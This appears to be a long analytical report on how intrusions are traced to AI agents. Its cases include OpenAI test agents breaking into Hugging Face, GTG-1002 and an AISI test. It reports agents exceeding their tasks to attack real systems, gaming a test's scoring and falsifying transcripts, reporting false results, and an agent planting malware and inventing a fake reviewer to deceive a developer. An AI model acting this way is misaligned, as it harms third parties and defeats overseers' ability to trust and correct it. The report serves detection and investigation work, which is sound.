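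The third version starts like the second, but Dana has died. She lived alone, and nobody has told the bank, the marketplace or the cloud host. The agent keeps trading, and the sales pay its bills.

| Who holds the records | Dana by hand | Dana's declared agent | Agent with no one in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Dana's verified identity; sales income; payments for stock and postage; she withdraws $300 a month | Same identity and types of payment, plus $60 for the server and model; she withdraws $240 a month | Same identity and payments as with the declared agent; $240 a month builds up |
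| Marketplace | Dana's verified details; most listings and replies in the evening | Same details; signed requests from the agent; activity at any hour | Same details, signatures and activity as with the declared agent |
| Cloud host | No account | Dana's name and card; a server that runs all day and contacts a model provider | Same name, card and server activity as with the declared agent |

The marketplace and the cloud host could easily tell the first version from the other two. Telling the second from the third is much harder, because in both the same software buys the same goods for the same customers. The payments differ only in that nobody withdraws the profit in the third version. After a year its account would hold an extra $2,880, but many living people also leave their profits in the bank. A perfect AI detector would not help, because it would flag both versions.

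The useful differences between the second and third versions are outside the transactions. In the second, Dana can explain why the agent bought 200 phone cases, lower its spending limit or switch it off. She also files a tax return and bears the losses. In the third, Dana is dead and nobody does these things. The money presumably belongs to her estate, but her heirs don't know that the business exists. A person's authority to act for someone else normally ends when that other person dies. Dana's agent still has a valid key and perhaps a valid mandate, but nobody is left who could change or withdraw her instructions.

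The Ninth Circuit's reasoning is also a poor fit for the third version. The court treated Comet as a tool because a customer was directing it to carry out specific acts, but Dana's agent is still following a general instruction from someone who can't direct anything.

An expiry date on credentials and mandates would help. If Dana had to renew hers in person every three months, the third version could run for at most three months after her death. A renewal that needed only a click would be much less useful, because anyone or anything with access to her account could click.

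The bank could also ask Dana to confirm her identity by video call before a deadline. Suppose 5% of living customers miss the deadline because they are ill, travelling or ignoring their post, while an agent with no one in charge always misses it. A missed deadline then has a likelihood ratio of 20 (100% ÷ 5%). If one such business in 10,000 has no one in charge, a missed deadline raises the chance that this is one of them to only about one in 500. That would justify following up, although an abandoned agent would still be an unlikely explanation.

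Suppose Dana's cousin inherits the business and withdraws $240 a month without ever checking what the agent does. He answers the bank's call, proves his identity and renews the mandate. Every record is accurate, and he is legally responsible for the tax and for any faulty goods. But the agent has no more supervision than it had before he inherited the business. The bank could discover this only by asking him what the business bought last week and whether he knows how to stop the agent.

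## How the known cases were traced to an AI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the best-documented intrusion by agents that nobody had sent, because the victim, the developer and several outside groups have all published accounts. Hugging Face knew that agents had broken in, but for a week after the intrusion ended, it didn't know whose they were. During that week, OpenAI didn't know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, although it had seen them misbehave.

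### What Hugging Face could tell

Hugging Face's monitoring software uses a language model to sort security signals. In its disclosure of 16 July, the company says that a combination of signals revealed the intruder. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the case, explains in an article for SANS that a combination was necessary because the early probing appeared as many low-confidence events, each too minor to pass on to a person.

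The alarm worked less well than this suggests. According to noze, Hugging Face admitted in its later technical timeline that several security tools produced signals but that the alerts didn't get the priority they needed during the attack. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that the software connected the signals but didn't alert the on-call team. OpenAI dates the agents' first command on a Hugging Face production server to 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The last action Hugging Face recovered came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, around when its security team cut off network access. The agents could therefore run commands there for about 46 hours.

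Hugging Face then had AI models review the log of the intruder's actions, which took hours instead of days. By 16 July it had concluded that an "autonomous agent framework" was responsible, probably one built on a harness for security research. It reported many thousands of actions, many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments), and a control channel that moved repeatedly between public services. A botnet can also spread its work over many machines and move its control channel, so these features alone don't rule out a script.

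Hugging Face correctly recognised an AI agent but said it didn't know which model the agents used. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, and OpenAI itself had reduced the safeguards for a test. Hugging Face hadn't suspected OpenAI and had instead considered a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) without restrictions.

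Hugging Face also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, as one would after any break-in by an unknown attacker. When OpenAI came forward five days after the disclosure, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, writes that Reuters had reported contact with the FBI, which declined to comment.

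### Which traces pointed to an agent

How the intruder worked and what it left behind are better evidence that it was an AI than how it got in. In the timeline, which Willison summarises, Hugging Face says that a human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses.

Evron's *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team* lists features of the intrusion that the team described to several hundred security managers. The logs contained comments that read like an agent's reasoning and a lot of made-up output. The intruder followed brilliant attacks with very basic actions. It tried many approaches at once, including some that no person would take, and tended to repeat attempts that had already succeeded. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) gives a similar list.

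The made-up output is probably the strongest of these signs. A script doesn't invent results, and a person has little reason to fill working files with claims about things that didn't happen. Comments that sound like reasoning are weaker evidence, because a human hacker who used an AI to write a program in advance would leave them too. They are more convincing if they refer to something the intruder had only just found.

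The traces also contained text from security benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI models can do. Few thieves would have a use for such text, so it would have been a striking clue at a bank, but it was less telling at Hugging Face, which hosts benchmarks. Evron also notes that legitimate use of agents on such a platform resembles an attack. Lee writes that the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure partly because it couldn't distinguish scattered benchmark code from rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence.

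The intruder's target was another clue. The only customer content it accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with two benchmarks, ExploitGym and CyberGym, according to the timeline's summary on Schneier on Security. Evron estimates that the attacker's use of AI models cost $100,000, about 20 times as much as the attacks on online shops described earlier. A criminal would be unlikely to spend that much on the answers to a test, but someone developing or testing AI models might, particularly if the computing power was their own.

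*Dead Drops in Public* (2026), by the AI security company HiddenLayer, shows how much an outsider could learn about the attack. The company found two public repositories on Hugging Face where the agents had stored tools and stolen files. The agents had uploaded 544 items over about eight and a half hours on 11 and 12 July, and HiddenLayer retrieved 510 of them. The repositories were open to anyone during the attack, so an outsider could in principle have noticed it before Hugging Face responded.

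The files made the intruder look capable but forgetful. It had built the same chain of logins at least three times instead of reusing the first. It attacked six copies of one service within six minutes and got identical results. At one point it shut down its own foothold and started a new one while leaving duplicates running. HiddenLayer offered several explanations, including limited memory and many copies of a model working in parallel. METR's finding that about 700 agents took part makes the second more likely, though both could be true. A large, badly organised human team would also duplicate work.

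The repositories contained the full transcript of an AI agent's session, including its private strategy notes. HiddenLayer describes these files as remnants of an earlier evaluation, which the intruder had copied from Hugging Face's infrastructure. An investigator could easily have taken them as proof that the intruder was an AI, but a human could have stolen the same files. HiddenLayer adds that the tools alone would not distinguish an agent looking for test answers from an attacker with much broader aims.

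The Cloud Security Alliance published its list of signs on 27 July and HiddenLayer published its analysis on 31 July. By then it was publicly known that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and signs of an agent are much easier to find when you know there was one. Of these accounts, only Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July came out before this was known. A fair test would give analysts traces from human intruders, scripts and agents without telling them which is which.

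### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had the opposite problem. It knew exactly which AI was running, but for weeks it underestimated what that AI was doing. Its incident report gives the following sequence:

- **26 May.** An internal team noticed an agent using a software package server as a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool reported scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
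- **5 July.** After the package server failed, staff found that someone had created an unauthorised account on it and gained administrator-level control. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew of.
- **7 July.** OpenAI resumed the evaluations. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

By 27 June, OpenAI could answer the first four of the five questions about the activity on its own network. The event was unusual, an AI model was choosing the steps, and the model and the operator were both OpenAI's. The staff on call got the fifth question, whether the activity was authorised, wrong. OpenAI had approved the evaluation but not the scanning, and they treated the scanning as an acceptable part of the evaluation. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages at the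 time.

Hugging Face might also have had a warning. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and used them to create a repository and a small application on the platform. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. The May activity would have been very hard to notice, because Hugging Face users routinely create repositories and applications.

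### How the two companies made the link

Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July didn't lead OpenAI to suspect itself. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave before its report came out.)

On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual requests involving accounts and permissions on its research network. Staff connected the requests to an ExploitGym run but saw no link to Hugging Face. While investigating, they found an outside storage account that the agents had been using, and saved its contents. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the saved files and asked Hugging Face to replace them.

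Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. It had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. OpenAI then concluded that the two incidents were probably the same, and announced this on 21 July.

The two matching credentials are the weakest of the three matches. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and if these two were among them, two unrelated intruders could both have found them there. The shared storage account and the internal server name are much harder to explain by coincidence.

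OpenAI's records of its agents' test runs show the agents discussing the attack on Hugging Face and carrying it out, which rules out an outside hacker. The three matches alone couldn't rule one out, because a hacker who had broken into both companies could have left the same storage account, credentials and server name. OpenAI behaved like a possible victim when it first called Hugging Face, and the evidence Hugging Face had at the time was consistent with that.

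| Question | When Hugging Face could answer | When OpenAI could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the event anomalous? | By 13 July | 27 June for its own network; 20 July for the break-in |
| Did a program choose the steps? | By 16 July | From the start, for its own agents |
| Was it an AI model? | By 16 July | From the start, for its own agents |
| Which model, and whose? | 20–21 July, when OpenAI told it | 20 July for the break-in |
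| Did anyone authorise it? | It knew at once that it hadn't; OpenAI's side became clear on 20–21 July | 20 July for the break-in |

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls Hugging Face's disclosure the victim's view and says OpenAI supplied the part the victim couldn't. At first the two accounts didn't seem to match. The Record noted that Hugging Face described a malicious dataset as the way in, while OpenAI described stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. The later reports placed all three in one longer sequence of events.

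OpenAI's own systems raised its alert on 19 July, and the credentials would have led it to contact Hugging Face even if Hugging Face had noticed nothing. But Hugging Face might then have treated the call as an ordinary report of leaked passwords and just replaced them. The companies made the link quickly because both had already collected evidence that they could compare.

### What provider records can and can't establish

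After the link was made, the best evidence came from OpenAI's records, and no victim could have collected anything comparable. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

These records changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face believed from its own evidence that the agents wanted to steal the test answers, which fits the five datasets they accessed. METR concluded from the agents' reasoning and messages that they were more interested in how the test was scored. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Someone who saw only which files they took would have had little chance of discovering this.

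OpenAI's records also show which model did what. The research model's agents carried out most of the intrusion, but one agent running GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of their methods on a different Hugging Face server. In Hugging Face's logs, both uses of the method would probably have looked like the work of the same intruder.

But the records aren't entirely accurate. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, and neither suggests that the agents hid the attack as a whole. Still, an investigator who relies on a single line of a transcript should check it against a log the agent couldn't reach. Hugging Face did something similar when it compared the records it recovered from the agents' outside base with its own platform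 logs.

The companies' timelines also differ. According to noze, Hugging Face's timeline shows the intruder running commands with full privileges on that outside base at 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI puts the first confirmed access of this kind at 11:34 UTC, about seven and a half hours later. The difference may be because OpenAI could not confirm the earlier commands. If so, the agents' own base contained evidence that OpenAI's records lacked.

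Outsiders also depend on the provider for access. OpenAI decided which period METR would study and could remove confidential information from METR's report. METR says that no important information was missing, except where the report mentions it. It also says that it considered whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from giving researchers access. There was so much material that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

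OpenAI now plans to have software check the reasoning of all its models that can use tools. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because METR's excerpts show agents stating their plans openly. However, OpenAI tuned its methods afterwards, when it knew what to look for, and its report gives no false positive rate. Because it runs evaluations with tens of thousands of agents, even a low rate could cause many interruptions. Staff had also already dismissed a correct alarm on 27 June.

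### When the developer has to tell the victim

In the Medicare case, there was no comparable exchange of evidence, and the Australian agency heard from OpenAI only after twelve weeks. The Hugging Face activity was traced nine days after the first break-in. OpenAI says it reviewed millions of past model runs after the Hugging Face incident, which may be how it found older cases such as the Medicare one.

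If the agency's staff had checked their logs in June, they would presumably have seen a visitor opening files that weren't meant to be public. That alone would have given them little reason to suspect an AI, since people often find badly protected files on government websites. A long delay also makes the developer's account harder to check, because many organisations keep detailed logs for only a few months.

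The Philadelphia police had even less information. They marked the false tip from Anthropic's model as spam, which was reasonable because the tip was worthless whoever had sent it. But once it was marked as spam, nobody at the department had any reason to ask about the sender.

Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches that happened during tests of their models. The developer running a test launched the agent, knows which model it uses and can read its instructions, but may not know that the agent has left the test and reached someone else's system. A developer's disclosure is therefore good evidence that its model was responsible, though it doesn't show whether the victim would ever have worked that out.

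Sometimes the target itself raises the matter, as Epoch AI did with the agents that probed its website. Its staff study AI for a living, which makes them more likely than staff at a government statistics office or a police tip line to consider an agent as an explanation.

### When the operator's machine gives the answer

Criminals often leave evidence of what their agents have done on computers that other people can reach. In June 2026, the security firm OpenAnalysis examined a compromised computer that someone had handed over for analysis. The firm found complete installations of Claude and Codex, with an unusually detailed record of what the attacker had asked them to do, according to VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation*. This is probably the case of the amateur in Addis Ababa mentioned earlier, since the tools match and researchers recovered agent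 sessions there too.

The attacker had often described his break-ins to the agents as professional security testing. A provider that read the same requests might have taken him for a legitimate tester, but on his machine investigators could read them next to the stolen data.

In November 2026, Google reported on an automated attack system found on an attacker's server, so the evidence again came from the attacker's side. Files on such a server can show how the system chose its steps, which a victim would have to guess from the results. They are less useful for finding the person behind the system, and they don't show whether any victims noticed an intrusion or suspected an AI.

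Sometimes investigators have only the traces left on the target. The clearest example is the intrusion of 10 May 2026 that Sysdig investigated. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* reports that the attacker used stolen cloud credentials through 11 different internet addresses, and that Sysdig believes an AI agent led everything after the initial break-in. Sysdig's conclusion rests on the attacker's behaviour and may well be right, but there is no transcript or control panel to check it against.

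### The known cases compared

The table covers cases in which an agent appears to have chosen many of the steps. The first row is the campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002.

| Case | Who noticed first | What showed that an AI acted | What showed whose it was | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, about 30 organisations, September 2025 | Anthropic | Its records of Claude Code sessions | Anthropic's investigation, which named a Chinese state-sponsored group | – |
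| Hacking attempts on urlquery.net, including March 2026 | Outside researchers | Changing tactics in public scans | For two of three attempts, similarity to agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own | – |
| Server intrusion, 10 May 2026 | Sysdig | Behaviour on the target | Not established | – |
| Computer with Claude and Codex, June 2026 | Whoever handed it over | Installed agents and their session records | The same computer | – |
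| Medicare portal, 18 June 2026 | OpenAI told the agency | OpenAI's account of its own model | The same | 12 weeks |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | The action log, later OpenAI's transcripts | Matching evidence, then OpenAI's transcripts | Nine days to find the operator |
| Philadelphia police tip, 18 July 2026 | Anthropic; the police saw spam | Anthropic's account of its own model | The same | Over ten weeks |
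| Alibaba's map service, 2026 | Swarmchasers | Conversations with the agents | Tencent's cloud; model and operator not established | – |
| Attacks using Cairn, autumn 2026 | Fagerland, Amazon and others | Unprotected control panels | Language of the instructions; no names | About a week or more for the online shops |
| Scan of over 460 targets, 2026 | Security researchers | Working files that the agent published by mistake | Language of the attacker; no name | – |
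| Attack system reported by Google, November 2026 | Google | Files from the attacker's server | Russian-language comments; no name | – |
| Test breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google | Disclosed by the developers | The developers' accounts of their own tests | The same | – |

In five of the twelve rows, the decisive evidence came from the company that provided the model. In four, it came from the operator's own machines or files. In the other three (the urlquery.net attempts, the intrusion that Sysdig investigated and the agents on Alibaba's map service), outsiders made a case for an AI without either kind of evidence, but they didn't identify the operator on their own. The urlquery.net researchers came closest to doing so, and they relied on a group of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed.

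The Hugging Face case is one of the five, although the company recognised an agent without OpenAI's help. It is also one of four cases in which outsiders concluded that an AI was at work without having a provider's records or the operator's machine. OpenAI later confirmed that Hugging Face was right. That is encouraging, but it is the only such conclusion a provider has fully checked, which isn't enough to estimate how often they are wrong.

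The table also shows that investigators can find the operator's machine without identifying the operator. The control panels in the Cairn attacks revealed the targets, the instructions and probably the model, but not the operator's name. When a provider investigates its own tests, it knows the operator from the start, so the hardest of the five questions doesn't arise.

### Are these cases typical?

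An AI intrusion is much more likely to appear in the table if it left decisive evidence with a provider or on an exposed server, so the table can't show whether AI intrusions usually leave such evidence.

Suppose agents carry out 1,000 intrusions. In 100 of them, a provider examines the right records or the operator leaves a machine exposed, and investigators recognise 80 of those as the work of an AI. The other 900 leave traces only on the target, and investigators recognise 27 of them (3%). The published list contains 107 cases, of which 80 (75%) have decisive evidence from a provider or an operator. That is the same share as in the table (nine of twelve), even though only 10% of the intrusions left such evidence.

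The table would look the same if 75% of all intrusions left decisive evidence and investigators recognised every kind equally often. A list of known cases isn't enough to distinguish these two situations. That would require knowing how often investigators miss an agent when they have only the target's logs. The Medicare and Philadelphia cases suggest that they can easily miss one.

The most obvious gap is agents that run on private hardware, because no provider has records that investigators can search. Investigators might still find an exposed control panel, as Fagerland did, but only if the operator was careless. A careful operator with a private model would leave traces only on the targets, and the table has few such cases.

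The table is also a poor guide to whose models cause the most trouble. OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the rows that depend on provider records, partly because both publish reports about their own models. A company that never looks for such incidents, or never discloses them, would not appear in those rows.

Mistakes can also remain in the list. If an analyst blames an AI for an intrusion that a person carried out with good scripts, the mistake could be corrected from a provider's records, but without an identified model nobody knows which provider to ask. Cases with weak evidence are therefore less likely to be recognised, and mistakes about them are less likely to be corrected.

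Statisticians have a way of estimating how many cases two incomplete lists have missed, called capture-recapture. Biologists use it to count animals. If one list has *a* cases, another has *b*, and *m* cases are on both, the estimated total is

*N* = *a* × *b* ÷ *m*

Suppose victims report 20 intrusions by agents using one provider's models, the provider finds 50 in its own records, and five appear on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 50 ÷ 5 = 200. The two lists contain 65 different cases, so about 135 would be missing from both.

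This estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. In practice, both the victim and the provider would tend to notice noisy agents such as those at Hugging Face, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The method also can't count cases involving private models, because they have no chance of appearing on the provider's list. And there are far too few known cases to use it. Of the intrusions in the table, only the one at Hugging Face was clearly discovered by the victim and the provider independently.

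A direct experiment would be more informative. Companies could let testers attack their networks at unannounced times, with some attacks carried out by people, some by scripts and some by AI agents running on private models. Their security teams would investigate as usual and record what they thought was responsible. If they recognised the agent in only five of 50 agent attacks, that would suggest about ten real cases for every one that investigators identify from the target's logs alone. The attacks by people and scripts would show how often the same teams wrongly blame an AI.

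## Who or what is behind the AI

Investigators who have shown that an AI carried out an intrusion still have to find out why. The AI may have followed its operator's orders. It may have pursued the operator's goal in a way the operator hadn't approved. Or it may have pursued a goal that nobody gave it, such as keeping itself running after its task had ended.

An AI agent's actions can look the same to the target regardless of who or what is behind them. For example, an agent might sign in to a company's server with a leaked password, copy the customer database and upload it to a rented storage account. A thief may have told it to steal the database. A security tester may have told it to look for leaked passwords, and it went on to use one. Or the agent may have been acting on its own, taking data to sell so that it could pay for its own server. The company's logs would contain the same sign-in,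 files and storage address in all three cases.

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, then at King's College London, divided attribution into three levels. The tactical level covers how an attack worked, the operational level its overall design and the kind of attacker it required, and the strategic level who was responsible and why. They argued that attribution is a matter of degree. Investigators reduce their uncertainty at each level, and how far they get depends on their skill, the time they have and the political stakes.

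Rid and Buchanan were writing about human attackers. With an AI agent, investigators may identify who is responsible without learning why the attack happened, because the operator who launched the agent may not know why it attacked a particular server. Soldiers and employees also exceed their orders, but investigators can question them and check their answers against what they knew at the time. An agent's explanation is weaker evidence, because language models sometimes produce made-up answers.

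### What would separate the three

| Evidence | Following orders | Exceeding orders | Serving an aim nobody gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Ask for the action | Set the goal but not the action | Set no goal that the action serves |
| Session logs | Steps follow from the request, often with the operator's approval | The agent picks a forbidden or unforeseen route to the goal | The agent works on something unrelated to its task |
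| Payment for computing | Usually the operator | Usually the operator | Possibly stolen accounts or money the agent has earned |
| Who benefits | Usually the operator | Often nobody | Perhaps only the agent, which gains money, access or computing power |
| After the operator stops | Activity stops | Activity usually stops | Activity may continue elsewhere |

The instructions are the best place to start, but they can contain lies, such as a thief's claim to be running an authorised security test. The target's owner can say whether there was such a test. When an operator's instructions are vague, such as "make money online", it is hard to tell which of the agent's actions exceed them. A signed agent credential doesn't help here, since it can identify the company running an agent but not the instruction behind a particular step.

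Payment records show whose account paid for the computing, but a thief may use a stolen card, and an operator still pays when an agent disobeys instructions. Asking who benefits is also less useful than it is with people. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to deal with a test that OpenAI had set them, and nobody gained from the break-in.

Activity that continues after the operator has stopped is not strong evidence of an aim that nobody gave. The agent in the resale example kept trading after Dana's death because her old instructions still applied. Suppose that, of 1,000 agents that break into systems, one serves an aim of its own and carries on after its operator stops. If 2% of the other 999 also carry on because someone forgot to switch them off, then about 21 agents carry on, and only one of them serves an aim that nobody gave it.

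### GTG-1002 and the 80–90% claim

The campaign Anthropic calls GTG-1002, which targeted about thirty organisations, is the best-known case of an AI carrying out most of an attack. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators claimed to work for legitimate security companies and split each attack into small technical tasks. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* explains that this was hard to notice because each task looked to Anthropic like someone testing their own systems, and to the target like the work of a busy engineer. The intrusion became visible only from the order of the tasks over time.

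Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually led it to detect the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it traced its extent, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. It confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the "tactical" work, based on the pace, number and pattern of the requests. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a stolen database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the findings and deciding what to take. In both examples, the person's share of the time was between about 1% and 14%.

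The share of time people spend on an operation is a poor measure of how much they control it. A judge may need only ten minutes to sign a search warrant that keeps police officers busy all day. By Anthropic's own account, people chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen logins, and which data to keep.

The estimate also seems to leave out much of the human work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hardest part was the framework around Claude, which people built. He thinks the same campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI.

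That framework makes it harder to say how much Claude decided. The framework tracked each attack and managed the move from one phase to the next, so ordinary software may have made some of the choices that people didn't. The pace, which peaked at several operations a second, rules out a person typing each request. Anthropic argues that it also proves the model was working autonomously, but a framework can send requests at any speed, so the pace doesn't show how many of the decisions were Claude's.

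Several outside experts doubted the figure. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, calls the operation "a hybrid model" in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* and thinks existing scripts could have been about as efficient. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agrees that the attacks themselves were trivial but finds it new and worrying that an AI largely ran the sequence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses that others could look for in their own logs. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared these privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wanted to know how often people had to intervene and which tasks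 standard tools could have done.

None of these critics had the session records, so they can't offer a better number. But the dispute matters more for judging what AI can do than for judging who gave the orders. Whether Claude did 50% of the work or 90%, Anthropic says that people chose the targets and directed Claude towards them, and it reports no sign that Claude pursued anything else. Claude did report results it hadn't achieved, such as logins that didn't work, which hindered its operators.

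### Naming a state behind GTG-1002

Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe its confidence as high. Anthropic's report gives no evidence for the attribution. Klein told CyberScoop that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and that the targets were ones China's Ministry of State Security would want. The group also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed inactive on a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence he couldn't disclose.

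The overlap in infrastructure could be strong evidence, but outsiders can't check it. The working hours are weaker evidence of nationality, since private hackers in the same country keep the same holidays. They are better evidence of who was in control. Claude doesn't need weekends, so an operation that stops on Friday evening probably depends on people for something, presumably the approvals in this case.

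Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model when they could run a private one that nobody was monitoring. She concluded that they wanted to be seen, perhaps as a message to Washington. This is possible, but the operators had worked to make their requests look harmless. They may have thought Claude was the best tool available and that their cover story would last longer than it did.

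### One order in the DeepSeek campaign

Unit 42 had better evidence of what the operator ordered in the campaign against more than 460 targets, because the agent had exposed the operator's files. The operator ran DeepSeek's model in the harness Hermes Agent and sent it commands through Telegram, a messaging app. Unit 42 recovered a single task that the operator had set in one session on 7 May 2026, after which the agent worked for a long stretch.

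The agent first found 84 servers running one AI development tool, failed to break into them, and judged the product not worth more effort. It then compared how widely people used ten families of software and settled on a different program, with 25,209 copies visible in China. It sampled about 100 of those addresses, checked around 40, and found three with a known weakness, but couldn't get into any of them.

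The session log contains the agent's reasons for dropping one program and choosing the other, which is good evidence that the model made those choices. The claim that no person intervened is a little less certain. Unit 42 says it could not recover any further input from the operator, and the operator had deleted files elsewhere on the machine. Unit 42 also says the agent did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes, which seems exaggerated. Someone who spent two minutes on each of the 40 addresses would need 80 minutes, plus perhaps a few hours for the research.

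The confirmed damage came from attacks that the same person made by hand, including commands run on 11 systems. The agent targeted Chinese systems indiscriminately, while the person returned to a Malaysian government body over several days. Unit 42 places the operator in Zhuhai, in southern China, partly because of the person's public activity on GitHub. An investigator who asked who would benefit from attacks on Chinese companies might have suspected a foreign government instead.

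The mistake that exposed the campaign also began with an order. After a command on Telegram, the agent started a file server in the operator's main folder instead of a separate one, which published the target lists, passwords for AI services and the agent's own session logs. The operator had presumably wanted to share only some files. The agent therefore seems to have followed orders throughout the attack but gone beyond them in a routine task.

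### What "autonomous" meant in Taiwan

In August 2026, the Israeli security company Dream announced that AI agents had hacked a government in Asia. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Dream recovered 1,395 files from the operation. The files described 12 waves of attacks over about four days in July, with up to eight agents working at once. The agents changed tactics when blocked and checked each other's findings, without human direction at each step. They compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

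The Financial Times identified the target as Taiwan. Blanchard and Satter (2026) report in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* that, a day after Dream's announcement, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed attacks on its agencies but described a mixture of manual work and AI agents such as OpenClaw. They also quote Cris Thomas, a researcher at the security company Semgrep, as saying that someone had to choose the target and set an objective. In SC Media, Kevin Surace of the security company TokenCore preferred the term "near-autonomous" because people had also assembled the framework and reportedly persuaded the model that the attack was an authorised test.

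These descriptions are mostly compatible. People can choose a target and leave every later step to an AI, which makes the activity AI-driven even though people ordered it. The only real conflict with Dream's account is the ministry's mention of manual work, which could refer to preparation, separate attacks or work that left no trace in Dream's files. The ministry says its own monitoring detected the attacks in July, but it may have learned about the agents from Dream, which had notified the affected government. If so, the two sources agree about AI partly because the ministry relied on Dream.

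Who chose the later targets matters more. The operation spread from the first government systems to connected organisations, including Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. If the operator listed these in advance, the agents were following instructions. If the agents found them through a shared login system and carried on, they may have targeted the nuclear agency without anyone asking them to. Thomas's remark doesn't settle this, because it concerns how the attack started. The operator's instructions might, but Dream declined to share its data with Reuters.

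The evidence about the operator is thin too. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that communications within the operation were in simplified Chinese, which mainland China uses, but so do Singapore and many Chinese speakers elsewhere. Dream named no state or group, and the ministry said only that the attacks came from overseas.

### False identities in a British test

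In July 2026, AI agents clearly exceeded their orders during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts by seven models to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access and had the developers' anti-hacking filters switched off. In ten of the attempts, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations.

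In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 was looking for a way into its simulated target. It found a real developer whose email address used a domain name it had also seen in the simulation (SC Media, *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, 2026). The agent wrongly concluded that taking over the developer's software would help it solve the challenge. It created a GitHub account under a false name and submitted a change containing hidden malware.

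Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the malware and posted a warning. The agent denied it and invented a second person, supposedly an engineer in Germany, who claimed to have checked the code and found nothing wrong. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, which shows that it planned to post the second opinion a few minutes after its own reply so that the two would look independent. Demir began to doubt himself, but ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed it was malicious. The developer rejected the change.

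AISI had set the goal but hadn't told the agent either to deceive anyone or not to. Willison finds it unsurprising that agents with internet access and no filters attacked real targets. AISI also found that some agents had received the wrong instructions, which made the task look impossible by the intended route, but others attacked real targets even though they had the information they needed.

AISI could make that comparison because it had run the same task many times, which is one of the best ways to find out why an agent did something. An investigator who has the model, the harness and the instructions can change one of them, run the agent again and see whether its behaviour changes. AISI's figures imply that nine of the 43 attempts with Mythos 5 involved unsanctioned actions, compared with one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that the model made a difference, though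 the attempts weren't fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts left by earlier ones.

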